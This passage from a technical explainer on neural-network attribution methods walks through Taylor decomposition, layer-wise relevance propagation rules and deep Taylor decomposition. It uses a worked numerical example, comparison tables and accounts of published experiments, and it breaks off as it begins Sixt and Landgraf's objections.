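Gradient × input therefore depends on where a scale has its zero, but not on its units. Recording lengths in centimetres instead of metres multiplies the value by 100 and divides the slope by 100, so the score stays the same. Converting a temperature from Celsius to kelvin adds 273.15 to the value without changing the slope, which changes the score. Nearest-root scores, by contrast, change with the units but not with the position of the zero.

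Networks that multiply signals together need another correction. For $f = x_1 x_2$ at $(1, 1)$, gradient × input gives each feature a score of 1, so the scores sum to 2, twice the output. Hesse and colleagues show that if $f(tx) = t^k f(x)$, dividing the scores by $k$ restores the correct sum. Here $k = 2$, so each feature gets ½, as it did from integrated gradients in the first section. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses the same halving in language models whose layers multiply two signals, because otherwise the attribution would double at each of these layers.

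### Roots where the gradient is zero

Without the threshold of 3, the origin is a root of the running example, since $f(0, 0) = 0$. It lies on the line where $h_1$ switches on, and standard software sets the slope of a ReLU at that point to zero. The gradient is then $(0, 0)$, so both scores are zero and the remainder contains the whole output of 7. A root such as $(-1, 0)$, inside the region where neither neuron is active, gives the same result without relying on that convention.

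This problem affects every non-negative function, because each root is a minimum and the gradient there is zero if it exists. Montavon and colleagues (2015) define $f$ as a non-negative measure of how much of an object an image contains. They require the biases of a one-layer network to be zero or negative, which guarantees that the origin is a root, and conclude that Taylor decomposition is applicable. The running example meets that condition, so the existence of a root is not enough. Either the function has to cross zero, as $g$ does, or the expansion point has to be chosen before the root is reached.

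*The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) takes the latter approach for individual neurons, expanding very close to the root on the side where the neuron is still active. For a whole network, the scores depend on which side is chosen. The root of $f$ nearest to $(3, 2)$ is $(1/3, 1/3)$, where all four linear regions meet. Using the gradient of the region containing $(3, 2)$ gives scores of $(5.33, 1.67)$, which sum to 7. The gradient of the region where only $h_2$ is active gives $(2.67, 3.33)$, which sum to 6, and the gradient where only $h_1$ is active gives $(2.67, -1.67)$, which sum to 1.

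Integrated gradients avoids the difficulty. *Towards Explaining Anomalies* (2018) describes the method as a sum of many small Taylor steps. On the straight line from the origin to $(3, 2)$, the gradient is $(1, -1)$ for the first seventh of the way and $(2, 1)$ after that. The scores are $(5.57, 1.43)$, which sum to 7 even though the gradient at the starting point is zero.

### Finding a usable root in a deep network

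The nearest root is easy to find in the running example because the inputs with $f \le 3$ form a convex set, which has only one point nearest to $(3, 2)$. Deep networks don't guarantee this, and the search takes many steps, each of which needs a gradient. Montavon and colleagues warn that the problem may not be solvable at all. DeepFool, a well-known search method, handles nonlinear classifiers by repeatedly treating them as linear around the current point. The shortest step to the boundary must be parallel to the gradient at the boundary point it reaches, but *Revisiting DeepFool* (2023) found that DeepFool's steps often are not, so the method can miss the nearest boundary point.

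Any root it finds may lie in a different linear region from the input. Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, stress that the approximation error is then unbounded, because the gradient in the other region can be very different. They add that the number of linear regions can grow exponentially with depth, which may leave only a tiny region around the input to search for a root. Gradient noise in deep networks, which a later section covers, adds to the problem.

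For smooth functions, part of the remainder belongs to no single feature. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) notes that second-order terms belong to pairs of features. For example, expanding $x_1 x_2$ at the origin gives first-order terms of zero, and the term for the pair contains the whole output. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) proves that any attribution method that is complete, is linear in $f$ and ignores features that don't affect the output must equal the first-order terms plus some attribution of the remainder. Such methods, when they use the same reference, can therefore differ only in how they attribute the remainder, which Taylor decomposition leaves out.

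The amount left out can be large. In the digit experiment from the previous section, Montavon and colleagues also tested nearest-root scores on a network with 400 hidden neurons. They used the nearest image whose output was below a tenth of the original as the reference, which also avoided roots with a zero gradient. The scores were mostly positive and picked out parts of the right digit, but their sum left out a large fraction of the output. The output at the reference can account for only about a tenth of the original output, so the rest of the missing amount must come from the remainder.

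A root that is easy to reach may also be useless as a comparison. Montavon and colleagues illustrate a good root with a photograph of a building in which only the building is blurred, leaving the trees and sky unchanged. The nearest root usually looks almost identical to the original image, because tiny changes to thousands of pixels can add up to a large change in the network's output. If the output is 100 above the threshold and has a slope of 1 for each of 10,000 pixels, lowering every pixel by 0.01 is enough to reach the boundary. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reports that for LeNet, a small digit classifier, changes of less than 0.1 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, were enough to change the classification of over 90% of test images.

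Such a root can still give scores with the correct sum. But the difference $x - \tilde{x}$ then shows the network's sensitivities rather than the object in the picture, so Bach and colleagues expected uninformative heatmaps from roots that look the same as the input. They also doubted their line search. Natural images are sparsely scattered among all possible images, so a straight line from one to its nearest neighbour in another class mostly passes through blends that look like neither. *IG2* (2024) instead looks for a realistic reference that resembles the input but that the model assigns to another class. This makes the comparison more meaningful, but every explanation requires a new search. Deep Taylor decomposition, covered in a later section, avoids searching over whole images by choosing a separate root for each neuron, where a simple formula is available.

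## Layer-wise relevance propagation as introduced in 2015

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) treats the network's output as a total, divides it among the neurons of the layer below, and repeats this layer by layer until it reaches the input. Bach and colleagues stressed that, unlike Taylor decomposition, LRP needs no root point and uses only the network's weights and its activations for the input under study.

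### Constraints on the scores

Bach and colleagues define LRP by constraints and leave the exact formula open. Every neuron has a relevance score, and the output neuron's score is $f(x)$. Relevance moves down the network's connections in amounts that they call messages. If $R_{i \leftarrow k}$ is the message from neuron $k$ to its input $i$, two equations must hold:

$$R_i = \sum_k R_{i \leftarrow k}, \qquad R_k = \sum_i R_{i \leftarrow k}.$$

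The first means that a neuron's relevance is the sum of the messages it receives from the layer above, and the second means that the neuron passes all of this relevance on to its inputs. The sum of all messages between two adjacent layers therefore equals the total relevance of each, so relevance is conserved at every layer.

In the running example, the output neuron has a relevance of 7. It adds $h_1 = 1$ and $h_2 = 6$, so these neurons get relevances of 1 and 6. Both features feed both neurons, so the constraints still allow any two feature scores that sum to 7. The constraints are tighter in an image network whose early neurons each cover a small patch, because a neuron's relevance can reach only the pixels in its patch.

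Bach and colleagues give an example of a solution that conserves relevance but explains little. It divides a linear classifier's output in proportion to the absolute size of each term, so the scores have the right sum but all have the same sign as the output. The house from the first section costs 160,000, with 200,000 for the floor area and −40,000 for the age. This method gives 133,333 to the floor area and 26,667 to the age, as if age had raised the price. Bach and colleagues prefer to use the terms themselves, 200,000 and −40,000, and to divide any bias equally among the features. They also suggest, as an optional constraint, that a larger positive contribution should never receive a smaller message when the neuron's relevance and summed input are both positive.

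### The basic rule

Let $z_{ij} = x_i w_{ij}$ be the contribution of input $i$ to neuron $j$, and let $z_j = \sum_i z_{ij} + b_j$ be the neuron's total before its activation function. The basic rule, which later papers call LRP-0 or LRP-z, shares out relevance in proportion to the contributions:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\, R_j.$$

In a linear network, this returns the terms of the sum. Bach and colleagues argue that the contributions are still a sensible measure when the activation function is increasing and equals zero at zero, as with ReLU and the hyperbolic tangent (tanh).

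In the running example, $h_1$ receives 3 from $x_1$ and −2 from $x_2$. Its total and its relevance are both 1, so its messages are 3 and −2. Neuron $h_2$ receives 3 and 4, plus a bias of −1. Its total and its relevance are both 6, so its messages are 3 and 4. The scores are

$$R_1 = 3 + 3 = 6, \qquad R_2 = -2 + 4 = 2.$$

The messages sum to 8, and the bias absorbs the remaining −1. In general, the messages from neuron $j$ sum to $R_j(1 - b_j/z_j)$, so with biases the basic rule satisfies LRP's constraints only approximately. Bach and colleagues allow the bias's share to be redistributed among the inputs. Dividing the −1 equally would give $(5.5, 1.5)$.

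### The equivalence with gradient × input

The scores $(6, 2)$ are the same as those from gradient × input in the previous section. The two methods agree in every ReLU network, which can be shown one layer at a time. Suppose that the neurons $j$ of some layer, with activations $a_j$, already have the scores $R_j = a_j\, \partial f/\partial a_j$. This is true of the output neuron, whose score is its own activation. For an active ReLU neuron, $a_j = z_j$, so $R_j/z_j = \partial f/\partial a_j$. The basic rule then gives

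$$R_i = \sum_j x_i w_{ij}\, \frac{R_j}{z_j} = x_i \sum_j w_{ij}\, \frac{\partial f}{\partial a_j} = x_i\, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i},$$

where the sums run over the active neurons. Inactive neurons have no relevance and a slope of zero, so they add nothing under either method. The layer below therefore has scores of the same form, and the argument repeats down to the input.

Sixt and Landgraf credit the result to Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just a Black Box*. The proof in that paper covers piecewise linear activations and requires the denominator $z_j$ to include the bias. Kindermans, Müller and colleagues (2016) gave another proof in *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors*. It treats each bias as an extra input fixed at 1 and covers max-pooling, a layer that keeps only the largest of several activations.

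If the denominator for $h_2$ leaves out the bias, the neuron's relevance of 6 splits in the ratio 3 to 4, and the scores become $(5.57, 1.43)$. They now sum to 7 and no longer match gradient × input. In this network, they match integrated gradients from the origin.

Ancona and colleagues proved a more general version in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*. For any activation function $g$, the basic rule equals the input times a modified gradient, in which the ratio $g(z)/z$ replaces the slope $g'(z)$ at each neuron. For ReLU, the ratio and the slope are equal. For tanh, the ratio is the average slope between 0 and $z$. At $z = 3$ the ratio is 0.33, while the slope is about 0.01. LRP can therefore pass relevance through a tanh neuron whose output has flattened out, where gradient × input gives almost nothing. For the sigmoid function,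 which is 0.5 at zero, the ratio grows without limit as $z$ approaches zero. Ancona and colleagues found that with sigmoid activations, LRP's scores concentrated on a few features and were not meaningful.

LRP is more general than methods based on derivatives, as Bach and colleagues pointed out, because its formulas don't require a differentiable activation function. But for the most common kind of network, their basic rule gives the same scores as a method based on derivatives and has the same weaknesses, including the implicit comparison with an all-zero input.

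Kindermans and colleagues illustrated one of these weaknesses by training a network with 200 hidden ReLU neurons on handwritten digits and adding increasing amounts of noise to the images. Without noise, the basic rule's heatmaps were very crisp, but some of this crispness came from the images themselves, because the background pixels were zero and so had to score zero. As the noise increased, the heatmaps deteriorated, while maps of the plain gradient stayed fairly stable.

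### Rules for small denominators

Bach and colleagues' objection to the basic rule was that messages can become arbitrarily large when $z_j$ is close to zero. Suppose a sigmoid neuron receives 5 and −4.99, so that its total is 0.01 and its output about 0.5. If its relevance equals its output, the messages are about 251 and −251. The ε rule prevents this by adding a small constant that pushes the denominator away from zero:

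$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j + \varepsilon\, \mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\, R_j.$$

The stabiliser multiplies each message by $|z_j|/(|z_j| + \varepsilon)$, so it absorbs some of the relevance. With $\varepsilon = 1$ in the running example, the messages from $h_1$ shrink by half and those from $h_2$ by a seventh. The scores are $(4.07, 2.43)$, which sum to 6.5.

In ReLU networks, gradient × input requires no division, so it avoids the problem that the stabiliser ε is meant to solve. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) recommends computing the scores with gradient × input and adds that the value of ε is somewhat arbitrary.

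A large ε is still useful for smoothing the heatmap. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* uses $\varepsilon = 0.1$ at every layer for this reason. Bach and colleagues noticed that larger values also reduced negative relevance. They suggested that a neuron's total is often small because large positive and negative contributions cancel, and that such neurons produce many of the negative messages. In the running example, $h_1$ is the neuron with opposing contributions, and the stabiliser shrinks its messages most.

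The αβ rule avoids cancellation by treating positive and negative contributions separately:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \left( \alpha\, \frac{z_{ij}^+}{z_j^+} - \beta\, \frac{z_{ij}^-}{z_j^-} \right) R_j, \qquad \alpha - \beta = 1.$$

Here $z_{ij}^+$ and $z_{ij}^-$ are the positive and negative parts of a contribution, and $z_j^+$ and $z_j^-$ are their sums, including the bias. This is the notation of later papers, which put a minus sign before $\beta$. The 2015 paper uses a plus sign and requires $\alpha + \beta = 1$, so its main setting of $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = -1$ is the same as the later α2β1.

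The αβ rule lets the user choose how much weight to give negative evidence, but the chosen parameters then fix the ratio of negative to positive messages at each neuron, which is 1 to 2 for α2β1. The amount of negative relevance in a heatmap is therefore a poor measure of the evidence against the class. In the running example, the only negative contribution to $h_2$ is its bias of −1, yet under α2β1 the bias receives −6 and the positive messages add up to 12. The features' scores are $(7.14, 5.86)$, which sum to 13.

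Setting $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$ removes negative messages entirely. For non-negative inputs, the result is the z⁺ rule:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{x_i w_{ij}^+}{\sum_{i'} x_{i'} w_{i'j}^+}\, R_j.$$

Samek and colleagues point out that Excitation Backprop, a method from another group, uses the same rule. In the running example, $x_1$ is the only positive contributor to $h_1$, so it receives all of $h_1$'s relevance, which is 1. The relevance of $h_2$ splits in the ratio 3 to 4, giving 2.57 to $x_1$ and 3.43 to $x_2$. The final scores are $(3.57, 3.43)$, which sum to 7 as conservation requires but no longer reflect that $x_2$ lowers $h_1$.

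The γ rule, which was added later, lies between the basic rule and the z⁺ rule. It replaces each weight $w_{ij}$ by $w_{ij} + \gamma w_{ij}^+$, which strengthens positive weights without discarding negative ones. *On the interpretability of neural network decoders* (2025) gives a version with no bias in the denominator. With $\gamma = 1$, this version produces scores of $(4.07, 2.93)$ for the running example. As γ grows, the scores approach those of the z⁺ rule, which *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (2025) lists as a known result.

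| Rule | $R_1$ | $R_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, bias in the denominator | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Basic, no bias in the denominator | 5.57 | 1.43 | 7 |
| ε rule, $\varepsilon = 1$ | 4.07 | 2.43 | 6.5 |
| α2β1 | 7.14 | 5.86 | 13 |
| γ rule, $\gamma = 1$ | 4.07 | 2.93 | 7 |
| z⁺ rule | 3.57 | 3.43 | 7 |

Three of the six rows conserve the output exactly, but the share of $x_2$ in those rows ranges from 20% to 49%. Bach and colleagues had no theoretical argument for preferring one rule over another, and listed the lack of an analytical justification among their open questions. Deep Taylor decomposition, covered in the next section, was an attempt to provide that justification.

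### LRP for bag-of-words classifiers

LRP also works on classifiers other than neural networks, and much of the 2015 paper concerns bag-of-words classifiers, which were still common at the time. Such a classifier describes many small regions of an image by lists of numbers, called local features. It compares these with a fixed vocabulary of typical features ("visual words") and summarises the image by how strongly each word occurs. A support vector machine then computes the output from this summary. Bach and colleagues reverse the process in three steps. First, they divide the output among the visual words. This division is exact if the classifier's formula is a sum over words; otherwise, they use a Taylor expansion around a root point. Next, they divide each word's relevance among the local features in proportion to how strongly each matched the word. If a word matched nothing in the image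 but still affected the output, all local features share its relevance equally. Finally, they spread each local feature's relevance evenly over the pixels it covers and add up what each pixel receives. The heatmap can't be sharper than the local features, some of which were 36 pixels wide.

### The experiments of 2015

Bach and colleagues tested LRP on four kinds of images, but most of their evidence is example heatmaps. They measured its effect systematically only for handwritten digits.

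In the simplest test, which used synthetic shapes, a bag-of-words classifier was trained to detect whether an image tile contained a polygon, with circles as distractors. In the heatmap of a larger picture, areas near polygons were positive, areas near circles weakly negative, and empty areas close to zero, although the classifier had never been given the positions of the shapes. For this classifier, the first of the three steps used a Taylor expansion, so the result isn't evidence for LRP alone.

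They showed heatmaps for buses, people, aeroplanes and cats in PASCAL VOC 2009, a dataset of everyday photographs. Faces and hands scored highly for "person". Fur scored highly for "cat", but so did wood and plaster with a similar texture and colour.

Bach and colleagues trained networks on MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits. Each network had three hidden layers of 1,296 neurons, and some used ReLU while others used tanh. They coded white pixels as −1 and black pixels as 1 so that blank areas could also receive relevance. In the heatmaps, the gap at the top of a 4 was evidence for "4" and against "9", and the missing strokes on the left of a 3 were evidence against "8". ReLU and tanh networks produced similar heatmaps.

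They then carried out a pixel-flipping test on the ReLU network that they had trained longest, which classified 99.2% of digits correctly. Flipping a pixel meant multiplying its value by −1, which turns black into white and white into black. They compared several orders:

- When they flipped the highest-scoring pixels first, the prediction for the correct digit fell quickly. It also fell quickly when they flipped only high-scoring pixels outside the digit's strokes, which turned 3s into 8s.
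- When they started with pixels whose scores were closest to zero, the prediction fell very slowly.
- When they computed scores for a wrong class and flipped the most negative pixels first, some 3s became 8s. The 4s became only somewhat more like 9s.

These results show that the scores contain information about the network, but they don't show that LRP is better than a simpler method. Bach and colleagues used the basic rule for these heatmaps. In a ReLU network, the basic rule is gradient × input, apart from rounding, so the test was in effect a test of gradient × input. The equivalence also explains why flipping worked well. Changing $x_i$ to $-x_i$ changes the class score, to first order, by

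$$-2 x_i\, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} = -2 R_i.$$

Flipping the highest-scoring pixels should therefore lower the score most, as long as the linear approximation holds. The test also shows that the ranking remains useful when many pixels change at once. The 2015 paper compared different flipping orders but did not compare LRP with other relevance scores. Samek and colleagues later cited a comparison on ImageNet in which disturbing the regions ranked highest by LRP lowered the class score faster than disturbing those ranked highest by sensitivity analysis.

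For ImageNet itself, the 2015 paper again presented only pictures, this time from a pretrained 1,000-class network. It compared $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $\varepsilon = 100$ and α2β1. The smaller ε gave the finest detail and the most negative relevance. A rooster's comb and the rim of an espresso cup scored highly, while a patterned wallpaper behind a table lamp scored low, which suggests that LRP does more than detect edges. The paper also includes failures, such as two photographs of toilet paper that the network barely recognised.

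### Different rules at different depths

Researchers first applied one rule to the whole network, which worked less well as networks grew deeper. The basic rule produced very noisy heatmaps in deep networks because of its link to the gradient. The αβ rule produced smoother heatmaps, but they often highlighted the same areas for different classes. Montavon and colleagues report that α2β1 worked well on CaffeNet, a fairly shallow image classifier, while α1β0 was more stable on the deeper GoogleNet.

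A composite strategy uses several rules in one backward pass. Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP*, describe the version that had become common practice:

1. Near the output, where each neuron is connected to the whole layer below, use the basic rule or the ε rule with a small ε. This keeps the explanation specific to the class.
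2. In the convolutional layers, where each neuron covers a small patch, use the αβ rule. This limits the noise.
3. At the input, use the flat rule, which divides a neuron's relevance equally among all its inputs. Using it in several of the lowest layers makes the heatmap coarser.

Until then, the argument for this combination had been based on how the heatmaps looked. Kohlbrenner and colleagues measured how much of the positive relevance fell inside a hand-drawn box around the object. They used about 10,000 photographs from PASCAL VOC 2007 with CaffeNet, and 50,000 from ImageNet with the deeper VGG-16. The table gives the average percentage inside the box. "Small" means that the box covered at most a quarter of the image.

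| Rule | VOC, small | VOC, all | ImageNet, small | ImageNet, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composite (α2β1 and flat) | 30.7 | 53.2 | 39.7 | 71.4 |
| Basic throughout | 23.6 | 48.0 | 23.6 | 63.2 |
| α2β1 throughout | 20.5 | 45.2 | 33.2 | 70.6 |
| α1β0 throughout | 16.3 | 40.3 | 30.6 | 69.9 |
| Same score for every pixel | 10.0 | 32.2 | 12.8 | 54.7 |

The composite did best in every column, with a clear advantage for small objects. But over all ImageNet photographs it beat α2β1 by less than one percentage point, and the composites that used α1β0 in the convolutional layers did slightly worse than α2β1 alone. Among the single rules, the basic rule did better than both αβ rules on CaffeNet but worse on VGG-16. Kohlbrenner and colleagues attribute its poor result on VGG-16 to the network's depth. They add that the αβ rules did badly on PASCAL VOC because its photographs often contain several classes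 of object, and these rules tend to highlight all of them.

The measure assumes that the networks recognise objects from the objects themselves rather than their surroundings. To check this, Kohlbrenner and colleagues covered either the box or the rest of the image with average pixel values. Covering the box lowered the class score more. This supports the assumption on average, though it could still be wrong for a particular photograph or class.

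The composite has spread to other fields, such as geoscience, where *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) uses it with and without the flat rule. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) uses the ε rule near the output, the γ rule instead of the αβ rule in the middle layers, and, at the input, the $z^{\mathcal{B}}$ rule, which is designed for pixels with a known minimum and maximum.

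Rules that work well for photographs may not work well for other data. *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs* (2026) compared four rules on artificial graphs where the nodes that determined the label were known. When these nodes formed a clear structure, such as a hub or a pathway, the ε and γ rules placed about 93–98% of the relevance on them and consistently outperformed the αβ and z⁺ rules. When the signal was sparse, no rule placed more than about 23% of the relevance on them. The study used the ε rule for the rest of its analysis.

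### An artefact in the horse photographs

Montavon and colleagues name model validation as one of LRP's uses. In a well-known case, the horse photographs in the first section, LRP produced the heatmaps that exposed the copyright tag. The older model was a Fisher vector classifier, a refinement of bag of words, so the three-step procedure applied to it. A heatmap can only suggest that a classifier depends on such a tag. Removing the tag from a photograph and running the classifier again tests this directly.

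Bach and colleagues had already found a milder case in their aeroplane heatmaps. Blue sky seemed to count as evidence for an aeroplane, as participants in the PASCAL VOC workshops had suspected, while the aeroplane's tail consistently counted against it. Samek and colleagues later compared the relevance inside and outside the object boxes for a deep network on PASCAL VOC 2007. Most of the relevance for aeroplanes lay inside the box, but the surroundings mattered much more for chairs and sofas. The bag-of-words model may therefore have relied on sky more heavily than the photographs required, although the two studies used different versions of the dataset.

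Such cases are also a reason to be cautious about judging heatmaps by object boxes. If the tag lies outside the horse's box, a heatmap that marks the horse scores better than one that marks the tag, even though only the second correctly shows what the older model relied on. Bach and colleagues rejected this kind of evaluation for their digits on similar grounds, because the blank space beside a 3 helps identify it as a 3.

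## Deep Taylor decomposition and the dispute over its foundations

Montavon and colleagues tried to give LRP's rules a theoretical justification with deep Taylor decomposition, which appeared as a preprint in 2015 and in a journal in 2017. The method expands each neuron's relevance around its own root point, passes the resulting terms to the neurons below, and repeats this until it reaches the input. Different ways of choosing the root points produce different LRP rules, so one can defend a rule by defending its choice of root points.

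The relevance of a single neuron is a much simpler function than the whole network, and its roots have a formula.

### One expansion per neuron

In the running example, the output is $f = h_1 + h_2$. Montavon and colleagues first treat this sum as a function of the two hidden neurons and look for its root. ReLU outputs can't be negative, so the only permitted root is $h_1 = h_2 = 0$. The slope is 1 in both directions, so the Taylor terms are the activations, 1 and 6. LRP begins in the same way.

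The next step expands each hidden neuron in terms of the features. While neuron $j$ is active, its relevance is

$$R_j = \sum_i x_i w_{ij} + b_j.$$

To find a root, start at $x$ and move in a straight line along some direction $v$, which can differ from neuron to neuron. The points on this line are $\tilde{x} = x - t v$. Setting the relevance to zero gives

$$\sum_i (x_i - t v_i)\, w_{ij} + b_j = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad t = \frac{R_j}{\sum_i v_i w_{ij}}.$$

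The Taylor term for feature $i$ is the slope $w_{ij}$ times the distance moved, $t v_i$. The message from neuron $j$ to feature $i$ is therefore

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{v_i w_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} v_{i'} w_{i'j}}\, R_j.$$

The fractions add up to 1, so the messages sum to the neuron's relevance whatever the direction. The bias affects the amount of relevance distributed but receives none of it. The formula is undefined only when the denominator is zero, which means that the line runs parallel to the neuron's boundary and never reaches it. For an inactive neuron, the input is already a root and all messages are zero.

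The root lies where the neuron switches off, and Montavon and colleagues use the slope from the active side. A single neuron has only one active side, so the choice of slope is unambiguous. It was ambiguous for the whole network in the running example because four linear regions meet at the nearest root of $f$.

### How the direction determines the rule

If the features can take any value, the nearest root is an obvious choice. The shortest path to the neuron's boundary is perpendicular to it, so $v_i = w_{ij}$, and the general formula becomes the $w^2$ rule:

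$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{w_{ij}^2}{\sum_{i'} w_{i'j}^2}\, R_j.$$

The weights into $h_1$ are $(1, -1)$, so each feature gets half of its relevance of 1. The weights into $h_2$ are $(1, 2)$, so its relevance of 6 splits in the ratio 1 to 4, into 1.2 and 4.8. The total scores for the two features are $(1.7, 5.3)$. Gradient × input gave $(6, 2)$, so the choice of root reverses their ranking.

The nearest root of $h_2$ is $(1.8, -0.4)$, which is not a possible input if the features can't be negative. ReLU activations are never negative, so this matters in every layer above the first. One way to keep the root non-negative is to reduce only the features with positive weights, in proportion to their values. The direction is then $v_i = x_i$ where $w_{ij} > 0$ and $v_i = 0$ elsewhere, and the general formula becomes the z⁺ rule from the previous section.

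This path ends where every feature with a positive weight is zero. The remaining contributions can only lower the neuron's total, so if the bias is zero or negative, the neuron must be off there and the path must have crossed a root. A positive bias could keep the neuron on for the whole path, but Montavon and colleagues allow only biases of zero or less.

When each pixel has a known minimum $l_i$ and maximum $h_i$, the path can instead lead to the permitted image with the lowest weighted sum, which has the minimum wherever the weight is positive and the maximum wherever it is negative. This gives the $z^{\mathcal{B}}$ rule. The table shows five directions applied to the running example, with 0 and 4 as the limits for $z^{\mathcal{B}}$.

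| Rule | Direction $v_i$ | Root for $h_1$ | Root for $h_2$ | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $w^2$ | $w_{ij}$ | $(2.5, 2.5)$ | $(1.8, -0.4)$ | $(1.7, 5.3)$ |
| $z^{\mathcal{B}}$ | $x_i$ minus its limit | $(2.4, 2.4)$ | $(0.43, 0.29)$ | $(3.17, 3.83)$ |
| z⁺ | $x_i$ if $w_{ij} > 0$, else 0 | $(2, 2)$ | $(0.43, 0.29)$ | $(3.57, 3.43)$ |
| γ, with $\gamma = 1$ | $x_i$, doubled if $w_{ij} > 0$ | $(1.5, 1.5)$ | $(0.43, 0.29)$ | $(4.07, 2.93)$ |
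| Basic, no bias in the denominator | $x_i$ | $(0, 0)$ | $(0.43, 0.29)$ | $(5.57, 1.43)$ |

Every row adds up to 7. From the second row to the last, only the root for $h_1$ changes. It moves down the line $x_1 = x_2$, which raises the share of $x_1$ from 45% to 80%. Gradient × input corresponds to expanding both neurons at the origin. The origin is a root for $h_1$, but the weighted sum for $h_2$ is −1 there, which is why the gradient × input scores add up to 8.

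The roots also explain why $x_2$ gets a $w^2$ score of +0.5 from $h_1$, even though raising $x_2$ lowers $h_1$. The $w^2$ rule compares the input with the root $(2.5, 2.5)$, and $x_2$ gets a positive score because its actual value of 2 is lower than its value at the root. The basic rule compares $x_2$ with zero and gives it −2, and both scores are correct for the reference each rule uses.

Montavon and colleagues want scores to be conserved and never negative, and call scores that meet both conditions consistent. They acknowledge that ruling out negative scores assumes the model contains no contradictory evidence. They also point out that consistency isn't enough to make a heatmap good, because spreading the output evenly over all pixels and assigning all of it to the first pixel are both consistent.

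### The constant-relevance assumption

In the running example, a hidden neuron's relevance is simply its activation. In a deeper network it also depends on everything above the neuron. Suppose that the layer above used the z⁺ rule. A neuron with activation $a_j$ then has the relevance

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j w_{jk}^+}{\sum_{j'} a_{j'} w_{j'k}^+}\, R_k = a_j c_j, \qquad c_j = \sum_k \frac{w_{jk}^+ R_k}{\sum_{j'} a_{j'} w_{j'k}^+}.$$

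Montavon and colleagues assume that $c_j$ is a positive constant, which does not change as the inputs to the neuron move towards its root. Then

$$R_j = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_i a_i\, (c_j w_{ij}) + c_j b_j\Big),$$

which is the relevance of a neuron in a shallow network whose weights and bias have all been multiplied by $c_j$. The multiplication leaves the roots where they were, and $c_j$ cancels from the general formula. The rules derived for one layer therefore apply to every layer, with no extra training and no search for roots. The argument needs the z⁺ rule everywhere except in the first layer, where the $w^2$ or $z^{\mathcal{B}}$ rule can take over.

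$c_j$ is not constant, since its formula contains the activations. In the journal version, Montavon and colleagues argue that it changes little because $a_j$ is only one of many terms in the denominator. This argument does not account for the relevances $R_k$ in the numerator, which can also change with $a_j$. Montavon and colleagues make a similar argument for layers that pool several neurons into one, where an additional factor stays the same if all the activations in the pool are rescaled or if neurons swap activations.

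The running example shows the effect if its two features are treated as activations from a lower layer. Under the z⁺ rule, $x_1$ has a relevance of 3.57, which is its activation of 3 times a factor of 1.19. If $x_1$ falls to 2 while $x_2$ stays the same, the factor drops to 0.83, mostly because $h_1$ has fallen to zero. This is a harsh test because the argument is about large sums and the example has only two neurons with two inputs each. The factor may well be steadier in a wide layer, but the method includes no check for this.

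To avoid the assumption, Montavon and colleagues also propose training a one-layer model, the min-max relevance model, to predict a neuron's relevance from the activations below it, and then decomposing the prediction. The model has to be trained alongside the network, and the scores are conserved only as well as it fits. In their digit experiment, its heatmaps were similar in quality to those from the constant-relevance shortcut, which they took as evidence that the shortcut's approximations hold in practice.

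### The original experiments

That experiment used the earlier task of detecting one digit next to a distracting one. The network had two layers of 400 ReLU neurons, each followed by sums over groups of neurons, and was trained to output 100 if the digit was present and 0 otherwise. Montavon and colleagues compared squared gradients, Taylor expansion of the whole network at a nearest root, and the two versions of deep Taylor decomposition.

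Expanding the whole network around the nearest root assigned spurious relevance to the distracting digit and left a large part of the output unaccounted for. Deep Taylor decomposition gave the distractor less relevance, and its scores were never negative. With the constant-relevance assumption, they added up to the output exactly. But the rules guarantee both properties in a network with no positive biases, so confirming them checks the implementation rather than the quality of the explanation. The lower relevance on the distractor is better evidence, although the comparison is based on a dozen example heatmaps.

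In a simpler network with one hidden layer, the $w^2$ and $z^{\mathcal{B}}$ rules both produced blurred heatmaps. The $z^{\mathcal{B}}$ heatmaps covered the digits completely and lined up well with them, while the $w^2$ heatmaps did not line up properly. This fits the formulas, since under the $w^2$ rule the pixel values influence how much relevance each hidden neuron has, but only the weights determine how that relevance is shared among the pixels.

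Montavon and colleagues also explained how CaffeNet and GoogleNet, both trained on ImageNet, classified photographs from Pixabay and Wikimedia Commons. They used the $z^{\mathcal{B}}$ rule in the first layer and the z⁺ rule above it. The heatmaps highlighted a shark's dorsal fin, the flame above matchsticks and the wheels of a motorbike. For sheep against a background of the same colour, and for a scooter in a busy street, much of the relevance went to the background. These networks have positive biases, which are not allowed in the theory, so Montavon and colleagues treated each bias as an extra neuron that could absorb relevance. They skipped the normalisation layers.

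The supplement to the 2015 preprint compares deep Taylor heatmaps with those from ordinary LRP. Deep Taylor was easier to apply because its heatmaps looked alike in every setting, while the best LRP parameters changed with the network and the data. On GoogleNet, for example, α2β1 tended to give heatmaps that were too sparse. But the LRP heatmaps were sharper and tended to put very little relevance on irrelevant parts of the image. Montavon and colleagues acknowledged this advantage and left explaining it to future work.

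### Sixt and Landgraf's objections

The derivation gave LRP a reputation for firm mathematical foundations. Then Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, found that the heatmaps of several LRP and deep Taylor rules did not depend on the weights of a network's later layers (discussed in a later section). Sixt and Landgraf (2022) looked for the cause in the theory. They proved four propositions by studying the exact recursion, in which each neuron's relevance is a function of the activations below it and the next expansion differentiates that function.

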